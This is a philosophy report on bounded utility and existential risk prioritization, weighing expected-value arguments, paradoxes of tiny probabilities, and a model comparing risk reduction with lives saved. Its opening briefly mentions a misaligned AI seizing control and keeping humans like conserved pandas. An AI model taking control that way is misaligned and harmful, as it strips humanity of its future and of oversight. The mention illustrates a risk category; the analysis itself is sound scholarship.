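# Bounded utility and the priority of reducing existential risk

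## The argument from the size of the future, and what a cap on value changes

An existential risk, as usually defined, is a risk of the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or of the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, adopts this definition and gives examples of the second kind. A global totalitarian regime might never end, or a misaligned artificial intelligence might take control and create a future of almost no value, while keeping some humans alive much as people now conserve giant pandas. Extinction is the simpler case, and most of the arithmetic in the literature concerns it.

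In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves names nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI among the technologies that pose existential risks. She adds that the possible loss is so large that even a tiny reduction in its probability could plausibly have very high expected value. Several philosophers go further and conclude that reducing existential risk should come before almost any other way of doing good.

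The best-known argument for prioritizing existential risk reduction assumes that good adds up without limit, so that twice as many happy lives make twice as much good. Bounded utility is the rival assumption that the numbers used to rank risky choices can never exceed some fixed ceiling, however much good a world contains. Because the argument relies on very large numbers, a ceiling seems to weaken it seriously. How much it does so depends on details that the statement "value is bounded" leaves out.

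### Bostrom's multiplication

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave the argument its classic form, starting with delay and then turning to risk. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds roughly 10^13 stars. Bostrom supposed that a very advanced civilization could draw 10^42 computer operations per second from each star, and that a human mind needs about 10^17. On those figures, the supercluster could run about 10^38 human lives at once, and each century of delay in settling it would lose roughly that many. He also offered a lower estimate for readers who doubt that computers could host minds. Ten billion biological humans around each star would make 10^23 people, and each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives.

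Bostrom argued that, for a utilitarian who wants the largest total of well-being, maximizing expected good means in practice minimizing existential risk rather than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could bring space settlement forward by decades at most. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the chance of never settling space by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

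The rule at work here is expected value theory. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe it in three steps: list the possible outcomes of an option, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. One option is better than another just when its total is higher. Applied to extinction, the rule gives a very short formula. Let p be the probability that humanity dies out soon. If it does, the world still contains the good of human history so far, V0. If it does not, the world contains V0 plus the good of the future, F. The expected value is then

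p × V0 + (1 − p) × (V0 + F) = V0 + (1 − p) × F.

If the probability p of existential catastrophe falls by a small amount d, the expected value rises by d × F, where F is the size of the future. The past does not affect this gain because it is the same whatever happens.

Bostrom said that his argument requires a measure of good that does not discount the future merely because it is later. The measure must also be "aggregative", by which he meant that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other happy people exist. He thought the conclusion would hold even if only a significant part of the good were aggregative enough. He also considered someone who cares only about people who already exist and thinks that none of them will live to enjoy the settlement of space. For that person, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of the six billion lives of the time. Bostrom placed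 this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes preventing it very important but not an overriding concern, so the overriding priority comes entirely from F.

### How many lives are at stake

Estimates of F differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give a modest one. If the Earth supports 10^10 people at a time, slightly more than are alive today, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^17 future lives over the billion years in which the planet may stay habitable. They also cite Bostrom's (2013) estimate for a spacefaring civilization of digital minds, which is 10^54 years of human-like experience, or 10^52 lives of a hundred years each.

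On the Earth-only figure of 10^17 lives, a project that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth 10^17 ÷ 10^6 = 10^11 lives in expectation. That is ten times the number of people now alive, and about as many as have ever lived, according to the estimate of 100 billion cited in Newberry (2021), *How many lives does the future hold?* Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for near-term good, at around $4,000 per life saved. At that price, saving 10^11 lives would cost $400 trillion, if there were that many people to save.

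| Future | Lives | Worth of a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk | Estimate of lives from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 10^10 people per century for a million years | 10^14 | 10^8 lives | Greaves and MacAskill |
| Earth, 10^10 people at a time for a billion years | 10^17 | 10^11 lives | Tarsney and Thomas |
| The Milky Way, without digital minds | 10^36 | 10^30 lives | Greaves and MacAskill |
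| Spacefaring civilization of digital minds | 10^52 | 10^46 lives | Bostrom's 2013 figure, in Tarsney and Thomas |

Nobody knows which of these futures would follow if humanity survived, so the calculation has to average over them, and the largest ones dominate the average. As Greaves and MacAskill point out, a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the average. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans adds 10^32 lives to it. Newberry estimates an expected total of about 10^30 lives, and still gets about 10^28 when he is extremely pessimistic about the more expansive scenarios. An average of 10^30 is only possible if the chance of Bostrom's 10^52 is at most about 1 in 10^22, which suggests how unsettled the top of the range is.

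The expected value of the future may be undefined. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson considers three claims that many defenders of the argument accept: that a life matters equally whenever and wherever someone lives it, that one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when its total value is at least as great, and that expected value theory is the right way to rank risky options. He argues that our evidence about the distant future plausibly supports a probability distribution in which extremely good and extremely bad totals become unlikely too slowly. The positive part of the expected value is then infinite and the negative part is minus infinity, so their sum is undefined. Expected value theory could then not rank any real option above any other. Wilkinson proposes strengthening the theory so that it can compare such options. He also discusses using a curved utility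 function to solve the problem, but does not endorse it.

Defenders of a cap on value can accept the first two of those claims. Adding happy lives can still make the world better, however many people it already contains. But they give up averaging the totals themselves.

### Capped value and capped utility

A value function gives each possible world a number for how good it is. Better worlds get higher numbers, and on the natural reading the gaps between the numbers also show how much better. A utility function gives each world a number used to rank gambles. According to expected utility theory, the best option is the one with the highest probability-weighted average utility. ("Utility" here does not mean a person's happiness, as it often does in discussions of utilitarianism.) If the two functions are identical, expected utility theory is just expected value theory. But Wilkinson explains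 in *In defence of fanaticism* that utility may be any increasing function of value, including a curved one.

Concavity and boundedness are two properties of such curves that are easy to confuse. A function is concave if each extra unit of good adds less than the one before. It is bounded above if it never exceeds some fixed number. The logarithm is concave but unbounded. In base ten, it gives 17 for 10^17 lives and 52 for 10^52, and it would pass a million with enough lives. A bounded curve that keeps rising must flatten much more severely than the logarithm does. Beckstead and Thomas point out that ordinary risk aversion requires only a concave utility function, while a bounded one amounts to fairly extreme risk aversion when the payoffs are large.

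*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) distinguishes a cap on how good a world can be from a cap on the utility function that should guide choices under risk. If goodness is capped, a world of 10^52 happy lives is better than a world of 10^17, but only slightly, because the smaller world has already achieved most of the goodness possible. If only the utility function is capped, the larger world is vastly better, even though the function levels off.

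Suppose a planner can either guarantee a future of 10^17 lives or take a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10^52 lives, with extinction if the gamble fails. Counted in lives, the gamble is far better, since it yields 10^49 on average. Now suppose outcomes are scored from 0 for extinction to a ceiling of 1, with the smaller future at 0.9 and the larger one just under 1. The guaranteed future scores 0.9, while the gamble's expected score is about 0.001. Someone who believes in capped value declines the gamble because the larger future is hardly better than the smaller one. Someone who believes in capped utility agrees that the larger future is enormously better, but declines because the odds are too poor. Both do the same calculation, multiplying f(W) by its probability and adding the results, where W is the total good in a world and f is the curve that flattens toward the ceiling. The first person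 calls f(W) the world's value, and the second calls it the world's utility.

For this reason, Beckstead and Thomas can apply their argument to utility by replacing the word "value" with "utility". In both versions, a ceiling is what stops a theory from being reckless, that is, from ranking an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough good above any sure good.

The two versions may not always be distinct. Russell notes that separating them requires a scale of how much better one world is than another that doesn't depend on how anyone should trade off risks, and that only some theories provide one. Some philosophers think "how much better?" is ambiguous until expected value theory gives it a meaning. On their view, uncapped value with capped utility is not a separate option.

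The match in arithmetic also depends on expected utility theory. Lara Buchak has defended a rival, risk-weighted expected utility theory, which represents caution with a separate function that transforms the probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under her theory, a small chance of a prize can still be worth any amount unless the utility of prizes has a ceiling. Since the separate function already represents caution, caution cannot explain that ceiling, which is more naturally read as a limit on value.

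### What the cap leaves open

If value is proportional to the size of the future, replacing the Earth-only future with Bostrom's digital one multiplies the value of every reduction in extinction risk by 10^35. If value is capped, the larger future can add no more than the gap between the value of the Earth-only future and the cap. On a scale from 0 to 1, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is then worth at most one millionth, however large the future might be.

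Extinction may still forfeit most of the possible value. If a world in which humanity dies out this century scores 0.1 and a world with a long, good future scores 0.9, then extinction loses eight tenths of the scale. If the world with extinction scores 0.899 instead, the loss is 800 times smaller. According to Forethought's essay, near-term extinction would be the one great loss only if the ceiling were low enough that most surviving futures come close to it, and high enough that the world is not close to it already.

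Four quantities determine where these scores fall. The scale of the cap, k, is the amount of good at which the curve has risen through a large part of its range. It is part of the ethical theory, and nobody can measure it. The secured value, V0, is the good in human history that remains even if humanity dies out soon, around 10^11 when counted in lives. The future at stake, F, is the good that exists only if humanity survives, from 10^14 to 10^52 lives on the estimates above. The background value, B, is any good in the universe that human choices cannot affect, such as the lives of long-dead animals or of civilizations in unreachable galaxies. B and V0 cancel out in the plain multiplication, but they may not on a curve, because together they can determine how far up the curve the world is before anyone acts.

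## Why put a ceiling on value, and what it costs

A ceiling on value rules out recklessness. It is harder to settle whether recklessness is bad enough to justify a ceiling, and whether the ceiling creates an equally bad problem. Beckstead and Thomas compare the two problems using a story about a deathbed.

### The devil's trades

A dying person holds a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so the expected number of years grows almost tenfold. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10^21, and the person almost certainly dies that night. The last ticket looks far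 worse than the first, even though each trade looked like an improvement.

One response, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, is to refuse at least one of the trades, however large the prize. Another, recklessness, is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first. The only other option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

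The proof that every theory must take one of these routes works for any numbers, not only the devil's. If a theory is not timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability. We can therefore start with any payoff x for sure and lower the probability in slight steps to any target, say one in a trillion, raising the payoff enough each time to make the new prospect better. If each step cuts the probability by 0.1% of its current value, this takes about 27,600 steps. The sequence cannot get stuck just above some special probability, because one more slight cut would cross it. If "better than" is transitive, the final prospect, a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast payoff, is better than x for sure. Since x and the target could have been anything, the theory is reckless.

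Larry Temkin has written at length about the possibility that "better than" is not transitive. Beckstead and Thomas, like Russell, mostly set that possibility aside. One reason to do so is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A may pay for each of a series of trades and end up with what they had at the start.

Under expected utility theory, the choice between timidity and recklessness depends on whether utility has a ceiling. If receiving nothing has utility 0, a payoff y with probability p has expected utility p × u(y).

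- If u has no ceiling, then for any sure payoff x and any p above 0, some y has u(y) > u(x)/p. Then p × u(y) > u(x), which is recklessness.
- If u never exceeds M, take any good x and any p below u(x)/M. Then p × u(y) ≤ p × M < u(x) for every y, so no prize is large enough.

The shape of the curve determines where the refusals begin. Suppose that n years of happy life have utility n/(n + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The dying person then accepts five trades, which leave a 0.995 probability of living 100,000 happy years. They refuse the sixth because 100,000 years already have a utility of 0.999001, so another 0.1% cut in probability would lower expected utility by more than any number of extra years could raise it.

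Some people could accept timidity when only their own years of life are at stake. In *Summary*, a short guide to Beckstead and Thomas's paper, Francis argues that it is much harder to accept when the tickets save other people's lives, since each further ticket multiplies the expected number of lives saved by almost ten.

Another way to be timid is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas show that the simple version fails when a prospect has so many possible outcomes that the probability of each one falls below the threshold. They fix this by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end, except to break ties. But any such threshold gives odd results for probabilities close to it. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just under the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability just over it.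 A smooth ceiling at least avoids this abrupt change.

### Prizes without limit

The oldest argument for a ceiling comes from the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, 2^n happy lives come into existence. There is a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, and there are infinitely many, so the expected total is infinite. Someone who maximizes expected lives must therefore prefer the gamble to any guaranteed finite number of lives. But the gamble always produces a finite number, so they must prefer it to every outcome it could have.

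This conflicts with prospect-outcome dominance, which is Beckstead and Thomas's name for the principle that if prospect A is better than each possible outcome of prospect B, then A is better than B. Suppose A and B are two separate St Petersburg gambles. Whatever the outcome of B, the reckless person would trade it for A, so the principle implies that A is better than B. But A cannot be better, because the two gambles are exactly alike.

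In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) describes a way to make money from someone with these preferences. The person starts with a sweetened gamble that yields 2^n + 1 lives. They know that once the coin has settled the result, they will pay $100 to exchange their prize for a fresh, unsweetened gamble, because they prefer that gamble to any finite prize. They also know that the sweetened gamble is better than the unsweetened one. So they pay $50 in advance to block the later offer, even though they could have kept the sweetened gamble for free.

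Beckstead and Thomas build a similar gamble from recklessness alone, without expected utility theory. They start with any payoff, then find a second such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, a third such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these payoffs at those probabilities is again better than each of its outcomes. To keep recklessness and avoid this result, one would have to reject the principle that a prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Beckstead and Thomas find that principle even harder to give up.

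A still shorter argument needs neither a utility function nor transitivity. Let Z be some baseline outcome, and suppose there is an endless series of outcomes A1, A2, A3 and so on, each more than twice as good as the last, in the sense that an even gamble between Z and A1 is better than Z, an even gamble between Z and A2 is better than A1, and so on. Now take a lottery with a 1/2 chance of Z, a 1/4 chance of A1, a 1/8 chance of A2, and so on, and replace each prize with the even gamble that is better than it. The new chance of A1 is half the old chance of Z, which is 1/4. The new chance of A2 is half the old chance of A1, which is 1/8. Every probability is the same as before, so if improving each prize improves a lottery, this lottery is better than itself.

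When outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, a weaker principle produces a contradiction: a lottery is better than nothing if all its parts are better than nothing, and worse than nothing if all its parts are worse. For example, a lottery might have outcomes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we group the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the groups contribute −1/4, −9/16 and increasingly negative amounts, so the lottery is worse than nothing. If we instead leave the first outcome alone and group the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the contributions are 1/2, 3/8, 27/32 and so on, so the same lottery is better than nothing.

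Defenders of unbounded utility can reply that principles which work for ordinary gambles may fail for these lotteries, which have infinitely many possible outcomes. This position is consistent. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) notes that Zachary Goodsell has constructed a decision theory that allows unbounded utility and keeps many of the core principles of expected utility theory. But the reply is weaker if such lotteries describe our real situation, and they may. Russell thinks that infinitely many hypotheses about the universe remain open, and that very good and very bad outcomes deserve significant probability.

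The usual axioms of expected utility theory also require a ceiling once they cover such lotteries. One of them, continuity, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is worse than Y. If X is a St Petersburg gamble, every mixture that gives it any chance has infinite expected utility, so none is worse than Y. As Kosonen points out, this makes bounded utility the orthodox view in decision theory, even though it looks odd in ethics.

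A reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good for sure. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. It follows from recklessness because if a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff beats a sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible, and who can either build a utopia or look for a way to achieve an infinite payoff. If they are obsessed with infinity, they will probably put nearly everything into the search and continue as their hopes fade, because they never become completely certain that it will fail.

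At present, infinity obsession might change our priorities less than one would expect. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a flourishing civilization would be relatively well placed to achieve infinite payoffs if they are possible, so protecting humanity's long-term survival may be best whether we focus on finite or infinite payoffs. The reasons would still be strange. For instance, the main reason not to smoke might be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value.

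### Extra lives that count for less

Some people would want a ceiling even if unbounded utility led to no contradictions. Tarsney quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who found the direct consequences of unbounded utility about as hard to accept as infinite utility. A person with unbounded utility would prefer a one in 10^100 chance of some sufficiently good prize, with death otherwise, to a long, happy and useful life.

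One reason to put a ceiling on value comes from population ethics and has nothing to do with risk. In the 1980s the philosopher Thomas Hurka argued that an additional person adds more value when few people exist than when many do. In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave a formula for a "variable-value" theory of this kind, though he did not endorse it. In this formula, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by 1 + c + c² + … + c^(n−1), where n is the number of people and c is a number slightly below 1. The sum grows with each additional person but never exceeds 1/(1 − c).

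If c is one ten-billionth less than 1, the sum has a ceiling of ten billion. It reaches about 63% of that ceiling with ten billion people and 99.995% with 100 billion. The theory is therefore close to adding up everyone's welfare when the population is small, but depends almost entirely on average welfare when the population is very large.

Variable-value theories appeal to people who want to avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than billions of excellent lives. With the same value of c, ten billion people at a welfare level of 100 make a world worth about 6.3 × 10^11, while no number of people at a welfare level of 1 can make a world worth more than 10^10. Temkin has discussed a related "capped model", in which each ideal, such as total welfare or equality, can add only so much to the goodness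 of an outcome, so no amount of one ideal can outweigh all the others.

Ng's formula limits only how much population size can add to value. If average welfare could rise without limit, value could too. A ceiling on value would therefore also require a limit on the quality of lives.

These considerations support a cap on value itself, whereas the paradoxes support a cap on whatever function we use to make choices under risk. Someone may find one set convincing and not the other. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams's classic statement of the view that extra happy years have bounded value even within a single person's life, but they doubt it, and they find a bound even less plausible for other goods. Kosonen likewise finds it odd that additional happy lives should matter less merely because many already exist.

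### The price of refusing

One defence of timidity is that a small fall in the probability of an enormous payoff is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer it with a raffle whose payoff is unlikely to begin with. A golden ticket has a 0.1 chance of coming up, and if it does, it triggers a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the mechanism so that it saves 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of a fault that leaves it saving only 999. This seems clearly better. A second modification raises the main figure to 100,000 and lowers the fallback to 998, which again seems better. After 1,000 modifications, the mechanism saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody.

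If each modification is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final version is better than the original. But a timid theory may rank a 0.1 probability of 1,000 lives at least as high as a 0.099 probability of any number of lives. In that case, the theory implies that at least one of the modifications is not an improvement. If the theory is timid in a different case, the same construction works with different numbers.

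The curve determines which modification the theory rejects. Suppose that saving n lives has utility n/(n + 10^10). The first nineteen modifications then count as improvements, but the twentieth does not. It would raise the number of lives saved on success from 10^22 to 10^23, but would save one fewer life if the fault occurs, and a fault is 99 times less likely than success. A defender of the ceiling might say that nobody has reliable intuitions about 10^22 lives. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same doubt about intuitions against recklessness, so it doesn't favor either side.

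Their next case involves no small probabilities at all. A fair coin decides between a very long happy life and a short spell of misery:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10^10 years already come close enough to the ceiling, the additional years in B are worth less than one second of misery, and A is better. Whether they come close enough depends on how quickly value approaches the ceiling. On the curve n/(n + 100), with misery counted as negative happy time, the extra years are worth about half a minute of misery, so B is still better. They would be worth less than a second only if the 100 in that formula were replaced by a number below about 18. But for any ceiling, some pair of large enough numbers gives the result that Beckstead and Thomas find implausible.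 Kosonen gives a moral version, also decided by a fair coin, in which a vast number of additional happy lives on heads may not outweigh one extra headache on tails.

Beckstead and Thomas add that a ceiling can make the ranking of options depend on events in distant galaxies, and that theories with a ceiling imply that we should take some strange long shots too.

### Better for no one and worse for someone

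Kosonen's main objection is to adding up welfare in the ordinary way and then applying a capped curve to the total. The objection relies on Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. Utilitarians often use this principle to argue against egalitarians and others who give special weight to how welfare is distributed.

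The simplest conflict involves one person, Alice, who can either have a guaranteed level of welfare or take a 50/50 gamble with a slightly higher average. If she should be neutral about risks to her own welfare, the gamble is better for her. But a utility curve with a ceiling must flatten somewhere, and where it flattens sharply enough, the guaranteed option has the higher expected utility. The capped theory then favours an option that is worse for Alice, even though no one else's welfare is at stake.

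A natural reply is that Alice should be cautious too, because her own good follows the same curve. Kosonen shows that the conflict then returns once other people exist. Suppose utility is W/(W + 10), where W is total welfare. Alice can have 10 units of welfare for sure, or toss a coin for 20 on heads and 6 on tails. By her own curve, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 0.52 against 0.50. The same coin toss also determines the welfare of a group of other people, whatever Alice chooses. Their lives contain 990 units of welfare in total on heads and are neutral on tails.

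| Alice's option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | total 1,000, utility 0.990 | total 10, utility 0.500 | 0.745 |
| Gamble | total 1,010, utility 0.990 | total 6, utility 0.375 | 0.683 |

Alice's possible gain adds only about 0.0001 because it comes in a world already close to the ceiling, while her possible loss subtracts 0.125 because it comes in a world far below it. The sure thing therefore ranks higher overall, although the gamble is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else.

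Changing Alice's attitude to risk does not remove the conflict if utility has both an upper and a lower limit. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to raise or lower her welfare by the same amount, and let the total welfare of everyone else vary. If the gamble were overall at least as good as no change at every such total, each extra unit of welfare would add at least as much utility as the one before, and utility would have no upper limit. If no change were at least as good as the gamble at every total, utility would have no lower limit. So the capped theory strictly favours the gamble at some totals and no change at others. What is best for Alice is the same at every total, so the theory must conflict with it at some of them.

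The objection rests on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If each person's good and the overall good both satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the overall ranking satisfies the Pareto principle, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights and no limit on the number of people, the sum has no ceiling. The objection still applies if the curve is called "value" rather than "utility", because the ranking of gambles is the same.

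The result counts against the cap but does not clearly favour any rival. Kosonen prefers to ignore small probabilities, and admits that this also violates Ex Ante Pareto. The thesis cites an argument by Goodsell that theories that rank equal-sized populations in the utilitarian way face the same problem if individual utilities are unbounded. A defender of the cap can therefore say that everyone has to give up the principle somewhere, although the capped theory violates it even in a simple coin toss.

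### Arguments that turn around

Wilkinson uses our ignorance of the past to argue for recklessness. Suppose someone prefers a modest sure good to a gamble with a tiny chance of a vast one. They do not know how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilization contained. If their uncertainty is wide enough, adding this unknown amount to both options makes the gamble stochastically dominant, meaning that it is at least as likely as the sure good to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. They should then prefer the gamble. Suppose also that known facts about ancient India should not affect the ranking. Once they learned what had happened there, whatever it was, they would no longer prefer the gamble. So they already know what years of research would lead them to conclude, yet must reject that conclusion until the research is done. Wilkinson finds this more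 absurd than recklessness.

Russell replies that Wilkinson's premises contradict each other. The argument relies on a principle of reflection, on which an option is not better than another if it would not be better given any possible answer to some question. The sweetened St Petersburg gamble stochastically dominates the plain one, so it should be better. But whatever the sweetened gamble turns out to pay, a reckless person does not think that result better than the plain gamble, so by reflection the sweetened gamble is not better. Stochastic dominance and reflection together therefore rule out recklessness. Russell adds that reflection principles, combined with other standard axioms, lead to expected utility theory with a bounded utility function.

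However, a weaker principle of reflection, which covers only questions with finitely many answers, is consistent with recklessness. Russell proves that this principle, together with the irrelevance of known background facts and some further assumptions, implies recklessness about goods or about bads. On one of his curves, n happy lives have utility −2^(−n), so each additional life halves the distance to a ceiling of 0. Adding a known number of distant lives to every outcome leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. But if negative values of n stand for unhappy lives, the curve falls without limit, reaching −1,024 at n = −10. Russell thinks it would be premature to be confident in any of the remaining positions.

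Tarsney asks how much the ceiling protects against recklessness. The standard examples compare a sure thing with a tiny chance of something vast. Most real choices instead make small changes to chances that are already substantial, as when a vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning. Similarly, humanity has a real chance of surviving and a real chance of dying out, and a good project shifts a little probability from extinction to survival. A person who dislikes recklessness will presumably want to say that some sure improvement is always worth more than a small enough shift in probability, however good the better outcome is.

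Tarsney proves that nobody can hold this without going round in a circle, provided that every outcome could be a little better. His proof works for any number of equally likely states. A version with three states shows the pattern, where each number counts how many times someone has applied the same improvement to the world:

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
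| P1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step adds one improvement in every state and then takes four away in a single state. With a thousand states instead of three, the large loss at each step has a probability of only one in a thousand, and adding more states can make that probability as small as anyone likes. A person who always prefers the sure improvement accepts every step. They end up with one improvement fewer in every state than they had at the start, P0, so they prefer P0 to the result.

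Tarsney concludes that people who dislike recklessness should allow preferences to be incomplete, so that neither the sure improvement nor the small shift in probability has to be better. Expected utility theory with a ceiling does not produce circular preferences, so it must sometimes favour small shifts in probability over sure improvements. One could weaken this result by making the top of the utility curve flat, so that any world at least as good as one with a trillion long, happy lives has the maximum utility. Tarsney finds that implausible, because further improvements would then count for nothing in risky choices.

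Tarsney applies the point to extinction. Suppose that humanity will probably survive and, if it does, will very likely have an excellent future. Saving one life for certain then most likely improves a world that is already close to the ceiling, so it adds almost no expected utility. A small cut in the risk of extinction shifts probability from a middling outcome to one near the ceiling. He therefore expects a person with bounded utility to prefer even a tiny reduction in that risk to saving the one life.

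## How much extinction forfeits on a capped scale

Tarsney does not say how many saved lives a small cut in extinction risk is worth to a person with bounded utility, and the answer could be a thousand or many millions. This section uses a small model to calculate the number. The model and its results are original to this report, and most of the inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration.

### The exchange rate on two curves

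Let V be the total good in the world, counted in long happy lives, and leave aside any background value. As in the uncapped formula, V ends at V0 if humanity dies out soon, which has probability p, and at V0 + F otherwise. Here are two simple curves that turn V into a utility between 0 and 1:

- u(V) = V/(V + k)
- u(V) = 1 − exp(−V/k)

Both curves start at 0 and approach a ceiling of 1 without reaching it. At V = k, the first curve is halfway to the ceiling and the second is 63% of the way there. When V is 100 times k, the first is still 1% short, while the second is short by less than one part in 10^43.

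Extinction forfeits u(V0 + F) − u(V0). If F is much larger than V0 and k, a world that avoids extinction has utility close to 1, so the loss is nearly the whole gap between u(V0) and 1. That gap is k/(V0 + k) on the first curve and exp(−V0/k) on the second. When V0 equals k, extinction forfeits about 50% of the scale on the first curve and 37% on the second.

A project that lowers p by an amount Dp raises expected utility by Dp times this loss. Suppose the same money could instead save d people who are alive today. Those lives add d to the total whether or not humanity dies out, so they raise expected utility by

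p × [u(V0 + d) − u(V0)] + (1 − p) × [u(V0 + F + d) − u(V0 + F)].

The second part is close to zero, because the curve is almost flat at V0 + F. For small d, the first part is about p × d × u′(V0), where u′(V0) is the slope of the curve at V0, or the utility that one more life adds there. The slope is k/(V0 + k)² on the first curve and exp(−V0/k)/k on the second. Setting the gain from the risk cut equal to the gain from the lives saved gives

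- d ≈ Dp × (V0 + k)/p on the first curve,
- d ≈ Dp × k/p on the second.

Without a cap, the answer is Dp × F. With either cap, F drops out once it is large enough.

Suppose V0 and k are both 10^10. This V0 is about a tenth of the number of people who have ever lived, because V counts long happy lives and many people died young or lived badly. Suppose also that F is the Earth-only future of 10^17 lives, p is 10%, and the project cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, so Dp = 0.0001. The table shows how many present lives the cut is worth, with a second column for a much smaller k.

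| Curve | k = 10^10 | k = 10^7 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10^13 lives | 10^13 lives |
| V/(V + k) | 20 million | 10 million |
| 1 − exp(−V/k) | 10 million | 10,000 |

With k at 10^10, the cap divides the project's value by 500,000 on the first curve and by a million on the second. Reducing extinction risk by one hundredth of a percentage point is still worth 20 million lives on the first curve and 10 million on the second.

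The second column is more surprising. Making k a thousand times smaller only halves the answer on the first curve, but divides it by a thousand on the second. This is because the exchange rate depends on the gap remaining below the ceiling, divided by the slope at V0. This ratio, the "effective scale", is the number of extra lives that would close the gap if each added as much as the next one does. For any smooth curve with a ceiling, d is roughly Dp times the effective scale, divided by p. The effective scale is V0 + k on the first curve, so it can never be smaller than V0, whereas on the second it is k.

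A Forethought essay gives tanh as an example of a bounded curve. Applied to V/k, tanh has an effective scale between k/2 and k, so it behaves much like the second curve. On the first curve, the risk cut can be worth a great deal even if the world is already close to the ceiling, although the essay requires that it not be. With k at 10^7, the world is already 99.9% of the way to the ceiling, and extinction forfeits only a thousandth of the scale. But saving a life today adds correspondingly little, and the risk cut is still worth 10 million lives.

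### How small the scale would have to be

A cap does remove the most extravagant bets. With k at 10^10, a world of 10^17 lives is one ten-millionth short of the ceiling on the first curve, so Bostrom's 10^52 lives can add at most that much, and someone who uses the curve is almost indifferent between the two futures. A project with a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction and thereby securing the 10^52 lives is worth 10^43 lives by plain multiplication and about 200 on the curve.

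However, the cap gives no reason to ignore a probability just because it is small. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending on AI safety would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, a figure they consider cautious. At that rate, a $10,000 donation lowers the risk by one in ten billion. They suspect that a probability this small might be a problem for an individual, though not for a society. But on the first curve, the same ratio applies to both. The donation is worth 20 present lives, against 2.5 if it buys bednets at $4,000 per life, and the ratio is also eight to one for the full $1 billion.

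Greaves and MacAskill also estimate the costs and effects of work on asteroids and pandemics. We can use their figures to calculate the price of cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, and then how large the effective scale must be for each project to match bednets. The third column keeps p at 10%.

| Project | Price of a 0.01-point cut | Effective scale needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|
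| AI safety | $10 billion | 2.5 billion lives |
| Survey of large asteroids, to 2012 | $20 trillion | 5 trillion lives |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | $55 trillion | 14 trillion lives |
| Finding the remaining asteroids over 10 km wide | $36 quadrillion | 9 quadrillion lives |

Asteroid surveys could not achieve a full 0.01-point cut, since the total risk from asteroids is far smaller than that. The prices serve only to compare the projects in the same unit. Without a cap, and with a future of 10^17 lives, all four are more cost-effective than bednets, the last one narrowly. With an effective scale of 10 or 20 billion lives, only AI safety is. A cap of this size therefore ends the priority of some existential risks but not others, depending on how much each risk costs to reduce.

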